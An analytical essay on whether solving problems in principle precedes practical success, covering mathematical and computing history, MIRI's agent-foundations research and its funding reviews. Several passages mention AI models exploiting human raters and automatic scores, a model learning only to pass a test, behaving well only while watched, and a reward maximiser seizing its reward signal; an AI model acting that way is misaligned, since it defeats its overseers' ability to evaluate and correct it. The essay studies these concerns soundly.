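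The first products with many users didn't need bootstrapping, because their computations are short enough to finish before the noise gets too large. Microsoft's Edge browser has used this kind of encryption since 2021 to check passwords against lists of leaked ones, and Apple has used it since 2024 to look up unknown callers. Twelve years after the solution in principle, people were using encrypted computation for a few narrow tasks, but bootstrapping, which made it fully general, was still mostly too slow.

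### Finding what the local lemma promises

In 1975 Paul Erdős and László Lovász published a lemma that mathematicians use to prove that something exists. Suppose a random choice could go wrong in many ways, each with a probability of at most $p$, and each way of going wrong depends on at most $d$ of the others. The Lovász local lemma shows that the choice has some chance of avoiding all of them if

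$$4pd\le 1$$

It doesn't matter how many ways of going wrong there are.

One example is a ring of 1,000 rules about 2,000 switches. Each rule concerns three switches and forbids one of their eight possible settings, and it shares one switch with the rule on either side. If you set the switches by tossing coins, $p$ is 1/8 and $d$ is 2, so $4pd$ is 1 and the lemma guarantees that some setting obeys every rule. But the chance of finding one with a single round of tosses is at best about one in $10^{50}$. Shannon's proof also gave people a way to find a good code, because a random code is probably good, whereas the lemma applies even to objects too rare to find by chance. A brute-force search through all $2^{2000}$ settings would succeed, so the problem was always in Class 1.

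In 2010 Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos published a two-line procedure. It first sets every switch at random. Then, as long as some rule is broken, it picks a broken rule and sets only that rule's switches at random again.

An example with six switches and three rules shows how it works. The first rule forbids switches 1, 2 and 3 from all being on. The second forbids 3, 4 and 5 from all being off. The third forbids 1 and 5 from both being on while 6 is off. Suppose the first tosses set switches 1 to 6 to on, on, on, off, off, on. This breaks the first rule, so we toss again for switches 1, 2 and 3 and get off, on, off. The first rule now holds, but switches 3, 4 and 5 are all off, which breaks the second. Tossing again for those three gives off, on, on, and all the rules hold.

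Moser and Tardos proved that the procedure finishes quickly, even though repairing one rule can break its neighbours. In the ring of 1,000 rules, it needs at most 500 repairs on average.

Moser had earlier explained the reason in terms of information. If you know that a rule was broken, you know how its three switches were set. A list of the repairs and the final setting are therefore enough to reconstruct every coin toss. Each repair uses three new tosses, but if the program always repairs the broken neighbours of a repaired rule before moving on, a compact list needs only about 2.75 bits per repair when $d$ is 2. After a very long run, the list and the final setting would therefore encode the random tosses in fewer bits than there were tosses, which is almost never possible.

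This procedure came 35 years after the lemma. In 1991, József Beck found a method that worked under a much stricter condition. By the early 1990s, programmers were also using similar random repairs on logic problems, without knowing when the repairs would succeed. Moser and Tardos replaced the original proof completely but kept its condition, which programmers can use to identify in advance problems the procedure is sure to handle.

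### Turing, Church and Kolmogorov

Soares's other two examples are weaker. He wrote that Turing and Church developed a theory that proved useful once computers existed, in large part by working out how to solve in principle what they couldn't yet solve with machines. But their main purpose in 1936 was to show that one problem can't be solved even in principle. They defined computation precisely so that they could prove that no program can always tell whether a statement has a proof. For his proof, Turing described the universal machine, which can run any program and which Solomonoff later used.

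A universal machine closely resembles a modern computer, but historians disagree about whether it helped anyone to build one. In 2014 Thomas Haigh argued that Turing's 1936 paper had little influence on the engineers who built the first electronic computers. Von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of a computer called EDVAC, which many later designers followed, doesn't cite it. Martin Davis and Jack Copeland give Turing a much larger role. They can point to the physicist Stanley Frankel, who remembered von Neumann urging him to study the paper in about 1943 or 1944, and to the computer Turing himself later designed.

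Konrad Zuse's work in Germany shows that Turing's theory wasn't necessary for building a general-purpose computer. Van den Herik dates Zuse's first ideas about a program to 1934, two years before Turing's paper. Zuse's Z3 was running in 1941, and people now recognise it as a general-purpose computer in Turing's sense. Soares can therefore claim only that the theory was useful after computers arrived, which is clearly true, since programmers still depend on it to know what no program can do.

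Kolmogorov published his axioms for probability in 1933. They treat the probability of a set of outcomes as a kind of size, like length or area, that adds up when sets don't overlap. Soares described earlier attempts at a theory as full of paradoxes. One real example dates from 1889, when Joseph Bertrand asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Kolmogorov's axioms remove the paradox by requiring you to specify the probabilities before you ask the question.

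People used probability successfully long before Kolmogorov stated his axioms. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game in 1654. Insurers calculated premiums from tables of deaths in the eighteenth century, and astronomers used probability to combine observations in the nineteenth. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann built a theory of gases on it. R. A. Fisher published his handbook of statistical methods in 1925. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who studied the sources of the axioms, found that Kolmogorov had mostly brought together ideas that other mathematicians had developed over the previous three decades.

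Kolmogorov's axioms of probability mattered most for harder questions, such as the random movement of a particle over continuous time. Practical methods for handling everyday uncertainty came before the axioms, so his work shows the value of clear foundations but is a poor example of solving a problem in principle before solving it in practice.

### How long each case took

The lags in the table run from the first solution in principle to the first clear practical success. The end points are partly a matter of judgement, especially for encrypted computation, where the 2021 date refers to a narrow use. For encrypted computation and chess, most of the delay came before the solution in principle, while for codes all of it came after.

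| Problem | Someone posed it | Solution in principle | Practical success | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess by machine | By 1836 | 1950 | 1997, Deep Blue | 47 |
| Codes close to Shannon's limit | 1948 | 1948 | 1993, turbo codes | 45 |
| Computing on encrypted data | 1978 | 2009 | 2021, password checks | 12 |
| Finding what the local lemma promises | 1975 | 1975, by brute force | 2010, Moser and Tardos | 35 |
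| General-purpose computing | 1830s, Babbage | 1936 | 1941, Zuse's Z3 | 5, but Zuse didn't rely on the theory |
| Reasoning about chance | 1654 | 1933 | By the eighteenth century, insurance | None, because practice came first |

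## Precedents where the strategy stalled or practice came first

In his 2015 post for MIRI, Soares credited humanity with "a reasonably good track record" at developing theoretical foundations decades in advance, "when we put sufficient effort into it". Six famous successes can't support that claim, because nobody records the theories that led nowhere, so we can't tell whether people tried the strategy six times or six hundred. The condition about effort makes the claim even harder to check, because anyone can blame a failure on too little effort.

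Critics can also choose examples that favor their view. Matrix multiplication, Nash equilibria and linear programming are well-known cases where theory and practice diverged, so we can't use them to estimate how often the strategy works either. But they show how a problem can remain unsolved in practice after someone has solved it in principle, and how people manage before the theory is ready.

### Matrix multiplication

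A matrix is a grid of numbers, and most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications of numbers. This method works, so the problem was always in Class 1. Theorists wanted to know how far the exponent could be reduced below 3.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found the first improvement on the textbook method. If you cut each matrix into four blocks, the textbook method multiplies pairs of blocks eight times. Strassen's method needs seven block products but more additions, and it multiplies the blocks themselves in the same way. In general, a scheme that cuts each matrix into $v$ rows and $v$ columns of blocks and uses $r$ block products has an exponent of $\log_v r$. For Strassen's scheme this is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81. For matrices with 8,192 rows, the textbook method takes about 550 billion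 multiplications and Strassen's about 97 billion. Programmers sometimes use his method for large matrices.

By 1990 theorists had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.376, and in the next 36 years they reduced it by less than 0.005. None of this was any use to programmers. Quanta Magazine (2022) described the record-holding algorithms as "of purely theoretical interest". *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) explains that the leading constant in such an algorithm's running time grows with $v^2$, and that in the best algorithms $v^2$ is larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Nobody could store a matrix large enough to divide into that many blocks.

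In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. The proof shows that suitable algorithms exist but does not construct one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Outside researchers soon re-proved the result in other ways. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplified the proof and extended it from the complex numbers to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) explains how to extend it to whole numbers.

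Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit algorithm. It rests on a way of packing polynomials together so that $c$ multiplications give $c+2$ results, though the polynomials become slightly longer. By repeating this often enough, one can reach any exponent above

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

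With $c=10$ this is about 2.367, just below the old record. With $c=100$ it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as $c$ grows. Pass still calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

Many theorists had hoped that the exponent would be 2, the lowest possible value, since the answer alone contains $n^2$ numbers. Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (*Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal*, 2021) that he wanted it to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and admitted that it was hard to tell scientific thinking from wishful thinking here. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, which showed that no exact method can have an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the prospect of proving any lower bound above 2 surprised Aaronson most.

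The proof uses networks that check whether a list contains repeats. Faster matrix multiplication would make it possible to compress many such networks into one, further than a known limit allows. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For matrices with $n = 8{,}192$ rows, that is about 320 million, so no exact method can reduce the textbook method's 550 billion multiplications by a factor of more than about 1,700.

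This limit resembles Shannon's limit for codes, but engineers came within a fraction of a decibel of Shannon's limit, while nobody has a matrix multiplication method that comes close to this one and is usable on matrices of realistic size. Theorists made steady progress on the exponent for 57 years, but almost none of it after Strassen reached a working program. Practical speed has come mainly from better hardware and from moving less data between memory and processor. Methods for small matrices have also improved a little. In 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs.

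### Nash equilibria

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The strategies may be random, as in matching pennies, where both players show heads half the time. Nash used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

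An obvious but slow way to find a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is to guess which actions each player sometimes uses. You then look for probabilities for each player that make all the actions the other uses equally good, and no unused action better. For any one pair of guesses, such probabilities are easy to find or rule out, but if each player has 50 actions, there are about $10^{30}$ pairs to try.

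Computer scientists have a name for this kind of difficulty. Imagine a building with $2^{100}$ rooms, each with at most one way in and at most one way out. A short program tells you where the doors of any room lead. You start in a room that has a way out but no way in. If you keep walking, you can never return to a room you have visited, because you would have to enter it by a second door. Since the number of rooms is finite, there must be a dead end ahead, but you may have to walk through a vast number of rooms to reach it.

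In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD as the class of problems that translate efficiently into finding an end of this kind. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two. With three or more players the task is to find a close approximation, because the exact probabilities may be irrational. The usual idea of NP-completeness concerns questions whose answer may be no, so it doesn't fit this problem, since every game has an equilibrium.

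PPAD-completeness means that a fast method for finding equilibria would also solve a family of problems for which no one had found fast methods in decades, though it doesn't prove that such a method is impossible. It also makes Nash's idea less useful to economists. As the computer scientist Kamal Jain put it, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market," and players who can't find an equilibrium may not play one.

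In practice, people mostly switched to easier problems. If two players have exactly opposed interests, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly, and the strongest two-player poker programs rely on that special case. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, had no guarantee of playing an equilibrium. Others look for a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A shared signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Traffic lights do this for two drivers at a crossroads. Linear programming can find these equilibria efficiently when the game is written out in full.

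This case matters for two of the ideas that moved alignment problems out of Class 2. Logical induction sets its prices by finding a Brouwer fixed point, and approximating such points is PPAD-complete in general. Agents that share a reflective oracle reach Nash equilibria, so an oracle that was fast for every game would have to solve the same problem. Researchers who want a version of either construction that runs with bounded computation must find special cases with enough structure, as the poker programmers did, or accept a weaker guarantee.

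### Linear programming

A workshop earns $3 on each table and $2 on each chair. It can make at most four pieces of furniture a day, including at most three tables. How many of each should it make to earn the most? Linear programming answers questions like this, where both the goal and the limits are simple sums, though real problems may have millions of variables.

The possible plans form a shape with flat sides, and some best plan always lies at a corner. The workshop's corners are no furniture ($0), three tables ($9), three tables and a chair ($11), and four chairs ($8). A program could find the best plan by checking every corner, so linear programming was in Class 1 as soon as anyone had stated it. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, instead moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step. Here it can go from $0 to $9 to $11, then stop because both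 edges from there lead to plans that earn less.

Dantzig did not expect the simplex method to work well on large problems. Ziegler, in *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?*, quotes his 1963 explanation that the method "might be expected, a priori, to be inefficient", because it could take a long path around the outside before reaching the best corner. In practice it was fast, and companies and armed forces relied on it long before anyone could explain why. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty made Dantzig's worry precise by building distorted cubes on which his rule for choosing edges visits every corner, or about $10^{15}$ corners with 50 variables. Kukharenko (2025) notes that researchers have found such bad cases for every known version of the method.

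Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time method for linear programming in 1979. It surrounds the answer with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball). If the centre breaks a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side and draws a smaller ellipsoid round the rest. With 100 variables, each step shrinks the volume by only about half a per cent. The proof was a landmark, but the simplex method was far faster on ordinary problems. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method, which moves through the inside of the region of allowed solutions, was both polynomial-time and fast enough to compete. Commercial programs now offer descendants of his method alongside the simplex method.

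Khachiyan's and Karmarkar's guarantees still depended on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. A strongly polynomial method needs a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on how many variables and limits there are. Stephen Smale put finding one on his list of problems for the twenty-first century. By 2024 researchers had solved special cases. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero* (2024) covers problems where each limit, or each variable, involves at most two nonzero numbers. OpenAI released an AI-generated solution for the general case on 24 November 2026, along with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, called these the two big open problems in optimisation in her post *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

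The conjecture held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners. Kukharenko had pointed out that a polynomial version of the simplex method would require the conjecture to be true. Because it is false, no rule for choosing edges can make the method fast in every case, since sometimes even the shortest path is too long. By then, people had used the method successfully for 79 years.

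The theory gave engineers a second practical method, through Karmarkar's work. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method let theorists prove that many problems with too many constraints to write down can still be solved in polynomial time. Other work explained why the simplex method succeeds. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that its expected running time is polynomial when small random errors disturb the numbers in a problem. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) reports that their formula included a term raised to the power of 30, so it was a poor guide to actual running times. Eleonore Bach and Huiberts later lowered the exponents.

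Duality, which dates from 1947 like the simplex method, was the most useful theory for someone who has to trust an answer. The workshop earns $3 per table and $2 per chair, which is the same as $2 per piece of furniture plus an extra $1 per table. It can make at most four pieces and three tables, so it can earn at most $2 × 4 + $1 × 3 = $11. This proves that the $11 plan is the best, whatever method produced it. Every linear program with a best plan has a proof of this kind.

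Linear programming is therefore strong evidence that engineers can use a method for decades before anyone understands why it is fast. It is weaker evidence against Soares, who wanted people to know exactly what problem a system was solving. Dantzig knew that from the start and could check each answer, but nobody has a comparable way to check that an AI system has the goals its makers intended.

### Vision and language

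AI is a harder test because Soares made a prediction about it. He contrasted Pearl's graphs with the expert systems of the 1970s to argue that the builders of those systems could also have called AI a field of special cases and approximations, and would have been wrong to give up on theory. He expected more discoveries as big as Pearl's.

Cannell credited neural networks with displacing hand-written rules, which he said had remained in use after Pearl's work in fields including robotics, computer vision, speech recognition and fighter jets. The trained networks were more complex than the old rules, he wrote, but the code that people had to write was much simpler. He thought that most Go programs still used hand-written rules. Eight months later AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

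Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how a machine builds its model of the world. He expected the programmer to explain clearly how to set up the system and why it would discover things like general relativity. In the alternative he offered Cannell, the programmer doesn't know either, because "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". That turned out to be a fair description of a large language model. Another commenter in the thread wrote that nobody sincerely believed superintelligence built from deep neural networks was just around the corner, a remark that a reader in 2025 called "deeply ironic".

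Soares was right to put questions about pictures and conversations in Class 1, and the practical solutions used something like his scoring box. For vision, researchers collected photographs that people had labelled. For language, the next word of a text supplied the right answer. A network can't tamper with a fixed file of examples while it trains on them, so the file did the job of an indestructible box. Developers lost this protection when they began to train models on people's ratings and automatic scores, and models learned to exploit both.

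Even Hutter doesn't credit AIXI with producing capable language models, although their arrival about twenty years after it also looks like a success for the strategy. The best evidence of AIXI's influence in Soares's post concerns people's confidence. He wrote that DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, among four signs that it was time to start working on general AI.

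By October 2023 Soares accepted that practical work had outpaced theory in developing capable systems. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he wrote that AI used to be a science whose members tried and failed to develop a theory of cognition. He no longer thought it feasible to finish alignment research before capable AI arrived, barring some uncharacteristically impressive theoretical triumph. One commenter compared modern AI to the Wright brothers' work on flight, arguing that aircraft designers could not have solved control in advance. The brothers started from the published aerodynamics, found that much of it was wrong and built up their own data. They solved the problem of steering once they had gliders good enough to practise on.

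### Whether practice overtook Class 2 as well

Matthew Barnett argued that experiments had solved more than Class 1 problems, which would weaken Soares's argument for working on the others. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he recalled that MIRI's researchers had presented it as very hard to write a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones as people do. Soares used to illustrate this in talks with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron and then floods the workshop because its instructions left out everything else the apprentice cared about. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, could judge ordinary outcomes of this kind about as well as most people, so a programmer could simply ask it. He concluded that this part of alignment had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, but not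 that alignment was solved.

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. Soares made the same point in *AI as a science*, writing that answering moral questions well mostly shows that a model can predict what people would say or want to hear, and reveals little about what the model pursues. A con artist, for example, understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge against them.

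This reply is correct but doesn't quite address Barnett's point, which was about having the function at all. Human writing is full of people judging each other's wants, and a model trained on it picks up many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's machine lacked. Training on text thus made progress on a problem that theorists had left in Class 2.

But a computable program can still fail the original test, because what it maximises may not match the original goal. Suppose the programmer of the diamond machine writes a line that shows each predicted future to a language model and asks how much diamond is in it. Every term is now computable. But if the prediction consists of camera images, a plan that fools the cameras scores as well as one that makes diamond. Even with accurate descriptions, a search through every possible plan will find the ones that the model overrates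 most, because the model judges outcomes well when they are like those in its training, and a powerful search looks for outcomes that are unlike them.

Practical work produced systems that can recognise ordinary good and bad outcomes before anyone had solved that part of the problem in principle. But nobody has a judge that stays reliable when a very strong search selects for outcomes the judge rates highly, or a method known to make a system care about what such a judge approves.

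### Alignment training without a theory

Developers now try to give models good aims by training and find out by experiment how far the effects spread, which is close to what Cannell recommended in 2015. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic worked with older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on one test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, a very different task from advising someone else. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

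Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model directly on cases like those in the test, which raised its score on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. A developer who had only the test would have mistaken the higher score for success.

Jack Lindsey gave a less hopeful summary in December 2026, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some kinds of training that carry over and one that doesn't, while Lindsey was describing what often happens across many efforts. Neither shows how frequently training generalises, since Lindsey was making a broad judgement and Kutasov and colleagues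 ran controlled comparisons on older models. Together they suggest that training can generalise in the right way, but that developers can't yet count on it.

A theory would help here by predicting which training carries over and how far. Researchers can say afterwards that models seem to learn more from reasons than from examples of good behaviour, and they can test that idea on the next model, which is how the Wright brothers worked. Soares objects that a test may differ from real use in the one respect that matters. His example is testing Bob as a possible dictator of your country by first making him mock dictator of your town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. A model in a fictional dilemma is in a similar position if it can tell that the dilemma is fictional. An audit can reveal that a model has only learned to pass a particular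 test, as one did for Kutasov and colleagues, but every audit takes place while people can still correct the model.

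## Deciding whether the strategy is worth pursuing

Researchers and funders considering work that starts from unbounded solutions have four things to estimate: whether the subject has a crisp theory, whether that theory would fit the systems companies actually build, whether it would be ready before they build them, and whether somebody else would do the work anyway.

A complete theory requires a yes to all of the first three questions, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each question a 50% chance of a yes if the earlier answers are yes should put the chance of success at one in eight. If other people would have succeeded anyway in half of those cases, the chance of making a difference falls to one in sixteen.

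### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI's research. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five, four on logical uncertainty and one on programs that reason about programs like themselves. The reviewers included seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four of Open Philanthropy's advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

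With one exception, the reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy said its advisers saw the total as comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It called its low opinion of the agenda tentative, partly because the most optimistic adviser, Christiano, had thought about these topics the longest.

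The funder published many of the reviews as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), and Soares answered them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One adviser objected that a guarantee about what a reasoner will eventually believe doesn't show whether a particular system is behaving sensibly now. This adviser preferred work like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a standard way of training agents by reward, makes them systematically too optimistic. Correcting this bias with double Q-learning improved the performance of neural networks trained this way. Soares agreed that this was good research but expected the machine learning field to do it without MIRI's help.

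Other advisers doubted that real systems would reason by proving theorems, and so did Soares. He used logic because mathematicians had no better tool for expressing claims such as "this program outputs 7". But he argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates something that doesn't work.

He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. Ten years later, that hope looks mistaken, because the leading systems are all large neural networks. The advisers' 20 years run until 2036, and deep learning has already produced systems that prove famous open theorems. The disagreement about how hard it is to align a system without understanding how it reasons remains.

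The review also shows how hard it is to judge such research halfway through. One of the papers gave a method for respecting logical relations between statements, and another gave a method for learning statistical patterns among them. Soares conceded that neither was very interesting alone, but he was interested in why the simple brute-force versions of the two methods didn't fit together. MIRI's attempts to combine the methods led to logical induction, which was still an unpublished result when MIRI presented it to Dewey and Christiano for the review. A leading machine learning researcher later reviewed it very favourably. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years largely for that reason. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable.

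### Dewey's odds

Dewey set out his own reasoning in 2017 about this work, which MIRI by then called highly reliable agent design. He took its aim to be a complete, principled description of how a system should reason and decide, ignoring efficiency. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI was unsatisfying as such a description and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if it matured and people did relatively little other alignment research. Taking other research into account, he lowered the figure to about 10 per cent.

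Dewey looked for cases where someone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided the problem, and found none. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the obvious candidates, but neither seemed applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support than MIRI's argument needed. He also noted that AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction), but showed little interest in this one.

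Dewey found another approach more promising, which accounts for the drop from 20 to 10 per cent. This approach trains a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, so it could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. Following Christiano, he argued that the system wouldn't need a perfect model of people, because even a vague understanding is enough to guess that users don't want to be killed. A roughly right system will ask users what to do and won't manipulate them, and their answers will bring it closer to what they want.

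Developers later trained models on human writing and human approval, so Dewey was right about which research would fit the systems people built. It is less clear that approval is enough, because models have learned to exploit the people and programs that rate them.

Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as favouring simple hypotheses and searching ahead. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful theory. He also compared early mistakes in AI design to a decision in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this still causes security flaws. The example shows that a small early choice can cause problems for decades, but it doesn't show that programmers needed a deeper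 theory, because they already knew how to store a length.

Both of Dewey's figures assume that the research reaches maturity, so a funder also has to multiply them by the chance that this happens in time. If that chance is one in five, 10 per cent becomes 2 per cent. A figure that low can still justify a grant if hardly anyone else will pay for the work, and Dewey was keen to support some of it for that reason. He thought MIRI was already about the right size. He also wrote that it would be wrong to give MIRI's views as little as a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

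### Four arguments for the same research

People who defend this research often mean different things by "useful". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for it and collects the objections to each.

| Argument | What the research should provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge relevant to safety, with no claim that this research matters most | It may also speed up AI capabilities |
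| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Other research clarifies ideas too, and a loose theory may not reach real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an AI that people understand from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any AI will behave | The same as for precise specification |

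The last two arguments differ in how many systems the theory has to cover. Let $P(x)$ mean that we can understand and predict how an advanced AI system $x$ will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes

$$\exists x\,P(x)$$

true, so one well-understood system is enough. Prediction requires

$$\forall x\,P(x)$$

which includes neural networks that nobody designed to be understood. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though John Wentworth had said that he was working towards it. The spread of deep learning has made this difference important. A theory of how to build one transparent AI helps only if somebody builds it, and companies are building something else.

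Dewey objects that even an exact theory might not apply to practical systems, or might take too many resources to use on them. This counts against the arguments about precise specification and prediction but has little effect on the other two. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also criticised deconfusion. He expected theories of rationality to remain imprecise, and he thought an imprecise theory could support conclusions only about things closely related to it. He thought alignment required a longer chain of reasoning, from the theory to a way of building systems and then to the behaviour of a particular system. Ngo questioned whether theoretical work was the best way to become less confused, since machine learning experiments might clarify the same ideas.

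Incidental utility is the easiest argument to defend because its claim is modest. Wei Dai made this argument for research on decision theory, but he also worried that such research could bring dangerous AI closer. He gave this worry as a reason for stopping his own work on the subject.

The record so far supports the modest arguments better than the ambitious ones. Researchers used AIXI's formula to show that a powerful reward maximiser would have reason to seize its reward signal, and applying that warning to real systems takes only one step. But nobody has built a capable AI from an exact theory of rationality. MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion, so when Dewey looked for complete descriptions in practical use, he tested a stronger claim than many of them were making. But someone who accepts only the argument for deconfusion has less reason to fund a complete theory and more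 reason to fund short projects that each clarify one problem.

### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "realism about rationality" for an attitude he thought lay behind agent foundations. He explained it by comparing momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation, with evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the idea of fitness just as much, but nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, since human minds and neural networks are both messy.

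He rejected AIXI as a counterexample because he thought a brute-force method doesn't provide a simple theory of intelligence, just as physics doesn't provide a simple theory of biology. This objection applies to unbounded solutions in general, because a program can be complete and still explain very little about the systems we care about.

Some replies defended the realist view. One commenter pointed out that biologists do study fitness with mathematical models, and that intelligence in general can have a fairly simple theory even if a brain is full of accidental detail. Another imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets move in circles and the other saying that nature is too complicated for simple rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors will discover how planets really move. Ngo answered that planetary motion happens to be easy to describe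 mathematically. He thought the second group would learn more by experiment if the question were what makes people happy or start-ups succeed.

The commenters also used matrix multiplication to argue about whether intelligence has a simple theory. One had come to doubt that it does, because better algorithms tend to be more complicated. The textbook method for multiplying matrices is simpler than Strassen's, which is much simpler than the faster methods that came later. The reply was that a simple algorithm is enough if any polynomial running time will do. This suggests there could be a simple theory of what intelligence can achieve in principle, even if every efficient implementation is complicated. Such a theory would help people judge what is possible, but it might not help them understand a particular neural network.

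Demski, by contrast, worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what words like "agency" and "intelligence" describe, and he thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. He didn't believe there was a "true rationality" to find. If he is right, people can reject realism about rationality and still want the research, but they then have to say how much confusion it will remove, which is no easier to estimate.

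By 2020 Ngo thought the disagreement was better described as being about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AIs whose behaviour worries us. He has since changed his mind about realism and now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. That makes him more hopeful about theory, but it doesn't favour starting with unlimited computing power, because if the same principles apply to firms and governments, researchers can study them there.

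### What MIRI did next

MIRI has changed direction several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it mainly pursued new research directions that required much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed".

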